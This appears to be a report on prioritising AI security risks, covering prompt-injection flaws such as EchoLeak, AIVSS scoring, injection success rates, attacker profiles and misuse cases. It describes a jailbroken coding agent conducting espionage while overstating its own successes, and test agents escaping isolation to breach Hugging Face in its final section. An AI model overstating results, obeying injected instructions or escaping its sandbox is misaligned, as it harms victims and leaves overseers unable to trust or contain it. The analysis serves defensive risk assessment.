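The retailer needs to rank weaknesses in its assistant alongside those in the web shop and the login server. Much of the assistant is ordinary software, including the order lookup, the refund tool and a *model gateway*, a purchased program that passes messages between the assistant and its language model. Flaws in products like the gateway can get CVEs, CVSS scores and EPSS scores, and CISA can add them to the KEV catalog. The model's tendency to follow instructions in customers' emails usually has no CVE, score or KEV entry.

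### Flaws around the model and weaknesses in it

Langflow, a popular tool for building AI agents, had an ordinary software flaw. One of its web addresses accepted Python code from anyone and ran it without requiring a login or isolating the code (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). An attacker could take over the server without sending any input to the model.

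EchoLeak, from 2025, was a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. It let an attacker extract private data from Copilot without the victim clicking on anything, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). The records for the two flaws look quite similar at first:

| | Langflow (CVE-2026-33017) | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) |
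|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 9.3 or 9.8, depending on the source | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NIST |
| EPSS | 0.247 on 8 June 2026 | 0.072 on 16 November 2026 |
| KEV catalog | Since 25 March 2026 | Not listed |
| CISA's note on exploitation | Active | None |
| Who installs the fix | Everyone who runs Langflow | Microsoft, on its own servers |

The Langflow scores and dates come from Paganini and from thrunt's *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability* (2026). CISA's note comes from MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). The EchoLeak scores come from the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

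The usual ranking methods work for the Langflow flaw. CISA gave federal agencies 14 days to fix it. Under the newer directive, they would have three days to fix an exposed server and would also have to do a forensic check, because attackers can automate the attack and gain total control. The flaw's EPSS score was only 0.247 more than two months after CISA had confirmed attacks, so the KEV entry is the better guide here.

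The EchoLeak scores are much less useful. Microsoft and NIST agree on how easy the attack is, but only Microsoft judged that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could also alter some data. NIST's score of 7.5 is what the retailer's search box would get if a visitor could only read the database. An EPSS score of 0.072 puts EchoLeak above about 94% of all CVEs, so a team working through its list by EPSS score would still reach it, even though Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025 and customers had nothing to install.

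The Hacker News reported no evidence that attackers had used EchoLeak. But when a product runs only on its maker's servers, the maker may be the only one able to see an attack. EPSS and the KEV catalog are therefore likely to be less useful for hosted AI services than for software that customers run themselves.

AI software can also need repeated fixes. CISA added another Langflow flaw to the catalog in July, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026), and a third in August. The August flaw affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, so version 1.9.0, which fixed the March flaw, was still open to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research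 Shows* reports that VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws for the first half of 2026 also includes AI gateways, agents and model-building tools.

A weakness in a model's behaviour is harder to remove. Programmers can fix the search box by changing a few lines of code, but further training or input filtering usually makes attacks on a model succeed less often without stopping them all. A CVE such as EchoLeak's therefore describes one route through one product, and closing it doesn't stop the model from following instructions that arrive by another route.

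### Scores made for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is an attempt to score weaknesses in AI systems. The current version, announced in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), starts with a CVSS version 4 score and adds points for what the AI agent can do.

An assessor rates ten properties of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. They are acting without human approval, powerful tools, control through ordinary language, use of wide context, unpredictable behaviour, decisions that nobody can trace, long-term memory, changeable identity, links to other agents, and the ability to modify itself. If *F* is the sum of the ratings, the formulas are:

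- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, and the ten ratings add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no effective defences, the total is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and raises the rating from Low to High. OWASP says that a large uplift is a reason to restrict the agent, for example by limiting its tools or memory. That is generally good advice, but this assistant's rating for tools is already 0. A retailer might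 reasonably doubt that inaccurate answers from an assistant with no tools deserve a High rating.

Little data supports the weights. OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on and hope to adjust once organisations report how well their defences work. All ten properties count equally, although OWASP's guidance names different ones as most important for different risks. A survey in December 2025 recorded which risks contributors thought were most severe, but it didn't measure attacks or losses. The contributors put goal manipulation among the top three, while OWASP puts it last in its list, which is supposed to be in order of severity.

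Evidence of real attacks hardly affects the score, which would rise only from 7.1 to 7.2 if attackers were using the weakness in the example. OWASP argues that a demonstration is nearly as bad as an attack because anyone can copy a prompt injection written in ordinary language. Such attacks are easy to copy, but EchoLeak had a public demonstration and no known attacks. For ordinary software, knowing that attackers use a flaw is among the best reasons to fix it early.

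Defences, by contrast, affect the score a great deal. If an assessor calls the defences strong, no weakness can score above 6.7, so even the worst is rated Medium. To prevent abuse, OWASP assumes defences are weak until the assessor shows otherwise.

Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are rated Critical and the other three High. OWASP also tells users to treat scores within the same band as equal, so the retailer would still have to choose among the seven. OWASP is working on a decision tree based on SSVC to use alongside the scores.

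STRIDE-AI uses a simpler risk matrix. An analyst rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, and a product of 20 or more is Critical. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rated their chatbot's weakness 4 × 5 = 20, or Critical, before the repairs and 2 × 5 = 10, or Medium, afterwards. But their likelihood rating mostly measures how easy an attack is. The top rating is for attacks that need little expertise and have automated tools, whether or not anyone carries them out. They don't give a rule for turning a measured success rate into a rating, so another analyst might have chosen a likelihood of 3 after the repairs, which would give 15, or High. They acknowledge that analysts may disagree.

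The impact scale has a similar problem for the retailer. A leak of personal data gets a 5, so leaking one customer's address could get the same rating as leaking the whole customer table.

### Why a success rate is not a likelihood

Tests of AI systems often measure an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. The likelihood of a harmful event also depends on how many people try the attack and how often.

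Suppose 1% of injected emails make the retailer's assistant issue a refund. If attackers send 200 in a month and each attempt is independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is then about 87%, compared with 1% for a single attempt. The 1% rate is invented, but Anthropic has reported the same rate in a test against an adaptive attacker, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk.

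Some developers now report rates for different numbers of attempts in their *system cards*, which describe a model and its test results. The figures below for indirect prompt injection come from the Claude Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), except those for Claude Opus 4.6, which come from the news site VentureBeat. The last column shows what the rate for one attempt would imply if attempts were independent.

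| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding task | 0% | 0% by 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
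| Muse Spark, indirect injection | not given | 16.5% within 15 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | not given | 20.0% within 15 | |

With safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 operating a computer was still 57.1% by the 200th attempt. The same model resisted every attempt in the coding task, so a single success rate for a model means little without a description of the task.

Repeated attempts succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. The gap is larger for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would have been about 99%. It is lower probably because nearly every attack fails in some test scenarios, while in others an attack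 succeeds within a few attempts. The retailer's only assistant could resemble either kind of scenario, so an average over many scenarios could be far too high or far too low for it.

Even when every attack in a test fails, the system may still be vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also look for scenarios that work instead of choosing them at random.

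Developers' results are hard to compare unless their models are given the same test. A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of task and for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of task, and Google published no injection figures for Gemini 3. None of these rates applies to the retailer's assistant, which runs on a different model that the retailer has trained further, so the team has to test its own system.

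### Ranking the assistant's risks

The team can now estimate the expected loss for three risks. It assumes that the lookup tool isn't yet restricted to the sender's own orders, so an injected instruction could extract the whole customer table. All the figures are invented:

| Risk | Calculation | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | 200 attempts × 1% × $200 | $400 |
| Data theft by injection | 5 attempts × 1% × $500,000 | $25,000 |
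| Known flaw in the model gateway | 10% × $400,000 | $40,000 |

The 10% is the team's own estimate for this retailer, not an EPSS score. The known flaw ranks first, so the team should start by updating the gateway. Refund fraud ranks last even though it is the most likely to happen at least once.

The number of data-theft attempts is probably the least certain input. Nobody has counted them, and a carefully worded injection can look like an ordinary complaint. At eight attempts a month, the expected loss from data theft would equal that from the gateway flaw, and at nine data theft would rank first. If the team thinks the number could be from 1 to 20, the expected loss ranges from $5,000 to $100,000, and the order of the top two is little more than a guess. The order would also change if more than 1.6% of attempts succeeded, or if the chance of an attack through the gateway were below 6.25%.

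The $400 estimate for refund fraud assumes that attackers don't learn from success. The attempts don't have to be independent, because the average number of successes is still 200 × 1% = 2 if they aren't. But suppose one fraudster sends all 200 emails and, after the first success, reuses the same wording, which then works every time. The average number of successes rises to about 114, and the expected loss to about $22,900, almost as much as from data theft. A low daily cap on refunds would prevent most of this loss. Without a cap, a test that counts each success once and then moves on to another wording could badly underestimate the loss.

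### Dividing the testing hours

Suppose the team has 40 hours for testing this month. Dividing them in proportion to expected loss would waste most of them. The gateway flaw would get about 24.5 hours, data theft about 15 hours and refund fraud about 15 minutes, but the team already knows about the gateway flaw and will install the update whatever a test finds. It needs perhaps two hours to check that the update works.

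Testing reduces risk only if the result can change what the team does. Suppose the team could stop data theft by having a clerk approve every reply that contains personal data, at a cost of $20,000 a month. At a theft success rate of 1%, the approvals are worth paying for because they would prevent $25,000 in losses.

Now suppose the team is unsure of the 1% and thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. The expected loss without approvals is $5,000 at the lower rate and $45,000 at the higher rate. If a test could show which rate is correct, the team would buy the approvals only at the higher rate. Its average cost would be half of $5,000 plus half of $20,000, or $12,500, compared with $20,000 if it bought them without testing. The test is therefore worth up to $7,500 a month.

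The number of attempts matters too. If the success rate were 1.8%, there would still be about a 40% chance that all 50 attempts in a test failed, and the team could easily conclude that the assistant was safe. With 300 attempts, the team should expect about five successes at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower. That would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart, if the 300 attacks differ from each other and resemble what real attackers would try.

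Refund fraud also deserves more than 15 minutes. In a few hours, the team could find out whether an email that worked once will work again and whether the daily cap holds. The answers could move the estimate from $400 to more than $20,000. The team might sensibly spend 2 hours on the gateway, 6 on refunds and 32 on data theft. It should revisit this division when it changes the model, because attacks could succeed at quite different rates against a new one.

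### What incident records leave out

Testing can improve the estimate of the 1%, but it can't predict how many thieves will write to the assistant. The retailer's team needs records of real attempts to estimate that, and public records are limited. The AI Incident Database collects reports, largely from the press, of harm from AI systems, and MITRE ATLAS includes case studies of attacks.

These records show that certain attacks are possible but not how common they are, because they rarely include failed attempts or the number of similar systems that nobody attacked. If ten shops report refund fraud, the risk to each shop is much higher if a hundred shops use such assistants than if a million do. A company may also keep an incident private, or never notice it. For example, an injected instruction can make an assistant send data to a thief and then reply normally to the customer.

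Popular products also attract more scrutiny. The number of published security warnings about an agent seems to rise with how widely people use it and how active its community is, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. A little-used agent with no warnings could therefore be less safe than a popular one with twenty.

A forecasting system like EPSS for weaknesses in AI behaviour would need several kinds of data that hardly exist yet:

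| What EPSS uses | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|
| A CVE for each flaw | An identifier for each weakness, with the model version, tools and permissions involved |
| Sensors that recognise attempts to exploit a flaw | Logs that link each action to the text behind it, and a way to recognise injections in any wording |
| A defined event within 30 days | An agreed event, such as an unauthorised payment or disclosure within 30 days |
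| Flaws that nobody attacked as well as those that somebody did | Records from systems without incidents as well as those with them |
| Dated records for training and testing | Dated records that are still useful after a change of model |

Recognising injections may be the hardest part. An attempt on the Langflow flaw has to send code to a particular web address, so a sensor can look for such requests, but a request to "include the ten most recent addresses" could come from a thief or a clerk preparing deliveries. The records would also go out of date quickly. If a new model cuts the success rate from 5.5% to 2.0%, past successes are a poor guide to future ones, although past attempts may still show what attackers want.

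Companies would have to share these records, since few have enough of their own. Specialists and officials surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents second among possible projects for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. But the retailer's logs contain customers' emails, and the retailer may not want competitors to know that its assistant gave away money. Keeping some of the records private, as EPSS does, would partly solve these problems.

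The retailer can start by logging every refund and lookup the assistant attempts, including those the tools reject, along with the email that led to each. It could also add a few invented customers to the order database. No legitimate request should involve them, so a reply that contains one of their addresses would be a strong sign of theft. After several months, the team could replace its guess of five attempts with a count, though the count would miss any attempt that failed without the assistant trying to use a tool.

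## Which actors do AI developers plan against, and how do profiles shape their tests?

The retailer can log attempts on its assistant and correct its estimates after a few months, but a company that trains a powerful model has to decide which attackers to prepare for before release, when nobody outside the company has tried to misuse it. Some attackers would want to steal the *model weights*, the learned numbers in a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Others could try to misuse the model through an ordinary account.

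### Five levels of thief

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, sorted attempts to steal weights into five levels of *operational capacity* (OC). Each level describes roughly the most that one operation can draw on:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
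| OC2 | One capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

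*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints these definitions and also applies them to the theft of training methods. The levels describe operations, so the same attacker can work at several levels. A skilled gang that scans the internet for careless companies is working at OC2, but it may reach OC3 when it spends months on a single target.

The budgets are a limited guide to what these attackers can do. An OC4 team of 100 people with $10 million for a year has $100,000 per person, which might barely cover salaries. The team's main advantage is its government's existing resources, such as legal protection and access to communications networks. RAND warns against judging an attack by its price because a state can develop a tool once and use it many times.

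OC3 is the most mixed level. It includes both gangs and disgruntled researchers, who have far less money and skill than a gang but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped the two because they cost about the same to defend against. But the defences overlap only partly, so a company that has stopped the gang may not have stopped the researcher.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods that could help someone steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. The experts helped to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each level of thief, OC1 to OC5. RAND used the ratings to define five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop most thieves at the OC level with the same number. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it blocks scores above 1. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher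 for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs defences against those eight only at SL4 or SL5.

Even a high security level leaves some risk. RAND expects SL4 to stop "most" standard operations by leading state institutions, and the top states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. As an illustration, suppose a company at SL4 has a 95% chance of stopping each operation and faces ten in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

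The experts also agreed much less about the strongest thieves than about the weaker ones. RAND suspects that the public record understates what states can do, because most of their operations stay secret. A company with a very dangerous model therefore has the least evidence about the attackers that matter most to it.

### Which levels developers aim for

A *frontier safety policy* is an AI developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Google revised its policy in April 2026 and raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which moves it towards SL3.

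In the previous version, which Zhang quotes, Google argued that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons were unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal its weights. This assumes that whoever steals the weights also uses them. But a criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and someone with no hacking skill could then use them.

The new level isn't a firm minimum either. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to judge its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The company may also release weights openly if it decides the benefits outweigh the risks.

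The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends SL4 to the whole industry. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model can replace the few specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. But the company says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. For the weapons threshold, it plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as its current ones. For automated research, it plans "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and it reported in April that it had launched them.

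According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic believes that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Otherwise, it thinks, a careful developer might fall behind, which would make the world less safe. A company acting alone does face this problem, but if every developer uses the others as its standard, none has a reason to improve first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead all developers to weaken their standards over time.

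Another obstacle is how much a company would have to change the way it works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting training methods at the two highest levels would require isolated facilities, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help. The researchers advise companies that might need them to start planning the slowest ones now, such as buildings.

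### How safety policies describe misusers

RAND's levels are for thieves. Most developers worry at least as much about people who use a model as customers, for example to get help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Twelve developers have published frontier safety policies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most of the policies describe dangerous capability thresholds, which the developer compares with the results of its tests. A threshold usually depends on whom the model could help, so Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the twelve policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. Some examples:

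| Developer | Description of the actor | What a tester would still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Computer science undergraduate level, with three months and $1 million of compute | Helpers and equipment |
| Amazon | "Moderately skilled", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks | Time, money, helpers and equipment |
| Microsoft | "A well-resourced and expert actor" | Everything except that the actor has expertise and resources |
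| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | None | Everything |

Magic's attacker is an undergraduate with $1 million to spend on computing. Few undergraduates have that much, but the description is specific enough for a tester to design an experiment around it and for an outsider to check whether the experiment matched it. "Well-resourced" is too vague for either purpose, because on RAND's scale it could mean a criminal group with $1 million or a top-priority state operation with $1 billion.

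A developer can remove much of this vagueness by defining its terms in a footnote. In the policy version Zhang surveyed, Anthropic referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The July version defines a well-resourced team as, for example, one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. Anthropic also sets the baseline as what such a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

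Developers want to know a model's *uplift*, the amount by which access to it raises what an actor can achieve. Uplift depends on what the actor could already do, so the same model gives a student and a professor different uplift. Two developers who test with different imagined attackers may therefore publish figures that look comparable but can't be meaningfully compared.

Zhang notes that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all say they want realistic tests. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of the effort it expects from people trying to misuse its models. Nobody can check whether its tests do this without knowing who those people are and what resources they have. Zhang also found that the twelve companies mostly keep their weights private. Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have mostly published no descriptions of attackers. He names DeepSeek and MiniMax as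 examples.

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found weaknesses beyond the descriptions of attackers. One group of criteria, risk identification, includes *risk modelling*, which means setting out step by step how a danger could turn into harm. The median score for that group was 16%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion in the group would have scored 47%.

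Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for risks they hadn't already listed, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. These scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the standard is demanding for a young industry.

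Weak risk modelling makes an actor profile less useful. Suppose a developer fears that a small gang will use its model to attack a power company. The gang has to choose a target, get in, reach the control systems and cause damage. If the developer hasn't written down these steps, it can't tell which ones the gang could already manage and which would need the model's help, so it may test the model on the wrong step.

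### Six attributes and 12,500 possible actors

Zhang proposes that every developer describe attackers by the same six attributes:

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S) | Writes prompts | Runs its own copy of a model | Builds tools around models | Changes a model's weights | Extends what anyone can do |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None | Knows concepts, follows protocols | Can plan an approach | Carries out work and solves problems alone | Mastery |
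| Organisational capacity (C) | One to four people | Up to about 12, with an informal leader | 12 to 30, with defined roles | 30 to 100, with central command | 100 or more, with lasting institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Its own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | (none) |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
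| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

RAND's scale has a single dimension, so a thief with more money also has more people, time and skill. Zhang's six attributes can vary separately. Five of them have five tiers and one has four, which gives 12,500 combinations, so a developer would have to choose the few it considers most worrying.

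Zhang based the financial tiers on the cost of past attacks. Nearly all of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fell in the lowest two tiers. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money, which puts them in the third tier. The sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. He considers the top tier preliminary because so few cases are that expensive.

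The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. For physical attacks, Zhang used 272 terrorism cases with known planning times. For cyberattacks, he used figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before detection, with a median of 14 days in 2025. He admits that the two datasets measure different phases of an attack. Mandiant's figures also depend on the defenders, since a patient intruder caught on the third day counts as a three-day case.

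None of the six attributes covers what the actor wants. This is reasonable for a test of what someone could do with a model, but a developer needs to consider people's aims to estimate how many would try.

Zhang fills in two profiles as examples. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone and has access to a shared university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals who want money quickly:

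| Attribute | Lone graduate | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S2: runs its own copy of a model | S3: builds tools around models |
| Domain knowledge | P3: can plan an approach | P2: knows concepts |
| Organisation | C1: works alone | C2: informal leader |
| Infrastructure | I2: institutional access | I3: its own facilities |
| Money | F1: under $1,000 | F3: $50,000–$1 million |
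| Time | T4: one to six months | T2: a day to a week |

An ordinary policy might count both the graduate and the criminals as "moderately capable", though they need different kinds of help. The graduate knows the subject but may struggle with planning and logistics, while the criminals have money and technical skill but know little about their target.

The examples also show how easily a profile can go wrong. Zhang describes the graduate as having little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which fits S1, not S2. He says the criminals rent their infrastructure, but I3 requires an actor to own and control it. Such slips could change a test. For example, an S1 user has to get past the filters on a developer's website, while an S2 user can run a downloaded model without those filters.

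The taxonomy is a proposal from a master's project, and no developer seems to have used it yet. Zhang checked it against published criteria for good taxonomies, but he made those judgements himself. A simple trial would be to give several teams the same written description of an attacker and see whether they choose the same tiers. If they don't, the profiles could leave as much room for disagreement as "well-resourced" does, even though they look precise.

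### How a profile sets the terms of a test

A developer designing a test has to decide how many attempts to allow, how much time and money to spend, which tools to provide, and whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Zhang wants developers to fix the attacker profile first and base these choices on it. That also prevents them from dismissing a worrying result by deciding afterwards that the imagined attacker was unrealistic.

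The number of attempts can greatly change a test's result. Testers often report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and Zhang asks whether 5 or 100 attempts better represent a given attacker. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a copy of the retailer's web shop. In this invented example, each attempt costs $50 in computing, takes six hours and succeeds 1% of the time.

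The criminal group can afford at least 1,000 attempts, but it has only a week. One computer can make 28 attempts in that time, so ten computers can make 280, at a cost of $14,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁰, or about 94%. If the group were in financial tier F1 instead of F3, with everything else the same, its budget of under $1,000 would pay for at most 19 attempts, and the chance would fall to about 17%. A developer that made a single attempt would have a 1% chance of success.

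The 94% is probably too high, because repeated attacks on AI systems succeed less often than they would if the attempts were independent, and the same may be true of repeated attacks by AI systems. The calculation also assumes that the group can tell which attempt worked, which is easy with a break-in. The graduate might need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether just one of the model's suggestions was any good, so 280 answers might help little more than a few would. A test should therefore allow only as many attempts as the actor could check.

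There is some evidence that tests with small computing budgets understate what models can do. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they had more computing power per task. Google acknowledges that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities, and says its tests should therefore be conservative.

The other attributes affect who takes part and how the test is set up. Zhang suggests representing the graduate with participants who have a doctorate or similar expertise, and with tasks that involve planning more than looking up facts. If the graduate could already do the first three steps of a task, testers can provide those steps, so that the model doesn't fail at something the graduate wouldn't need help with. For the criminals, he suggests several sessions, and questions about unfamiliar targets.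 Participants also need time to get used to the test environment, so that their early confusion doesn't affect the results.

Zhang thinks safeguards should depend on the actor's tier of technical sophistication. A test for a Tier 1 actor might use only cleverly worded prompts, while one for a Tier 4 actor could include retraining the model to remove its refusals. This works for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but if the weights are open, one expert can remove the safeguards and publish the result for beginners to download. Developers of open-weight models should therefore assume that someone has removed the safeguards, whichever actor they are planning against.

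These tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out, and a stronger imagined attacker makes ruling it out harder. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently exclude the possibility that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A precise profile would have let outsiders see how much the test participants differed from the people Anthropic was worried about. But it wouldn't have let Anthropic exclude the possibility, since no developer can recruit a state weapons programme as test participants.

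Zhang also wants independent auditors to check whether companies' tests match their declared profiles, and a public registry to record each profile before the results are known. Medicine and economics have similar registries because researchers used to report their results selectively.

### Learning from misused accounts

After releasing a hosted model, a developer can base some of its attacker profiles on real attackers instead of imagined ones. The developer can see what each account asks, how the model replies, when and how fast requests arrive, and which network addresses they come from. Analysts can then link accounts that have these details in common, as the retailer's team grouped its three phishing incidents.

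OpenAI announced in February 2024 that it had worked with Microsoft to close accounts belonging to five groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's threat intelligence team described how government-backed groups used Gemini and reported that Iranian groups used it most. Both companies could compare activity on their AI services with what security analysts already knew about these groups, which makes it easier to identify which group is using an account.

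Anthropic published the most debated case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The operators posed as employees of a security company doing authorised tests and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

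Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. Anthropic was also highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Outside researchers questioned the evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could use to look for the group in their own systems. Beaumont also thought that existing defences would probably detect the attackers' tools, most of which were publicly available.

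Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting the victims or its detection methods, but outsiders then have to take the attribution on trust. The logs are strong evidence of what the operators asked Claude to do but weaker evidence of who they were, because someone who can pose as a security tester can also disguise their location.

The estimate of Claude's share is similarly limited, because people may have spent weeks choosing targets and building the software that directed Claude, and little of that work would appear in Anthropic's records. Claude's own reports of success are also unreliable. Anthropic found that it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so counting break-ins from its messages would have produced too high a total.

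Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't see how it is used, close an account or withdraw the model. A gang that runs a model on its own computers leaves traces only with its victims, who may never learn that AI was involved. Threat reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore describe people who chose a monitored service and got caught. More careful attackers may already prefer models that nobody monitors, but the reports can't show how many do.

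### Do AI agents belong on the list?

The OpenAI agents that escaped from an isolated security test and breached Hugging Face in July 2026 fit none of the profiles described so far. They count as threat actors if the term covers systems as well as people and groups, but several parts of a normal profile fit them poorly.

The motive is the hardest part to fill in. Analysts usually look for money, politics, revenge or espionage, but an agent in a test has an assigned task and may pursue it by a route its developer didn't foresee. Someone at Hugging Face listing the company's enemies and their motives would not have thought of another company's test.

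Resources are hard to assess because the agents have none of their own. They use the developer's computers and budget. The developer can start hundreds of copies without recruiting anyone, whereas Zhang's organisational tiers are based on the assumption that a group of a hundred needs leaders and time to build up. His first attribute, skill at using AI, makes little sense when the actor is itself an AI system.

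If OpenAI's testers had listed the agent's access as "none outside the test environment", they would have been wrong. A profile normally records what an actor can reach now. For an agent, the developer should also record what it could reach if the isolation failed, and what it could do there.

Some parts of a profile work better for agents than for people. A developer can measure an agent's skills directly, repeat the measurement, and keep complete logs of what the agent does, which it could never do with a criminal gang.

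An agent can try a different route if a defence blocks the first, so a team that treats it only as faulty equipment will probably underestimate it. One objection to calling agents threat actors is that this makes the company look like a victim of its own software. OpenAI chose to switch off the agents' usual guardrails and rely on the isolation, so the incident could count as an engineering accident. A team can list the agent as a threat actor and still name the person responsible for running it.

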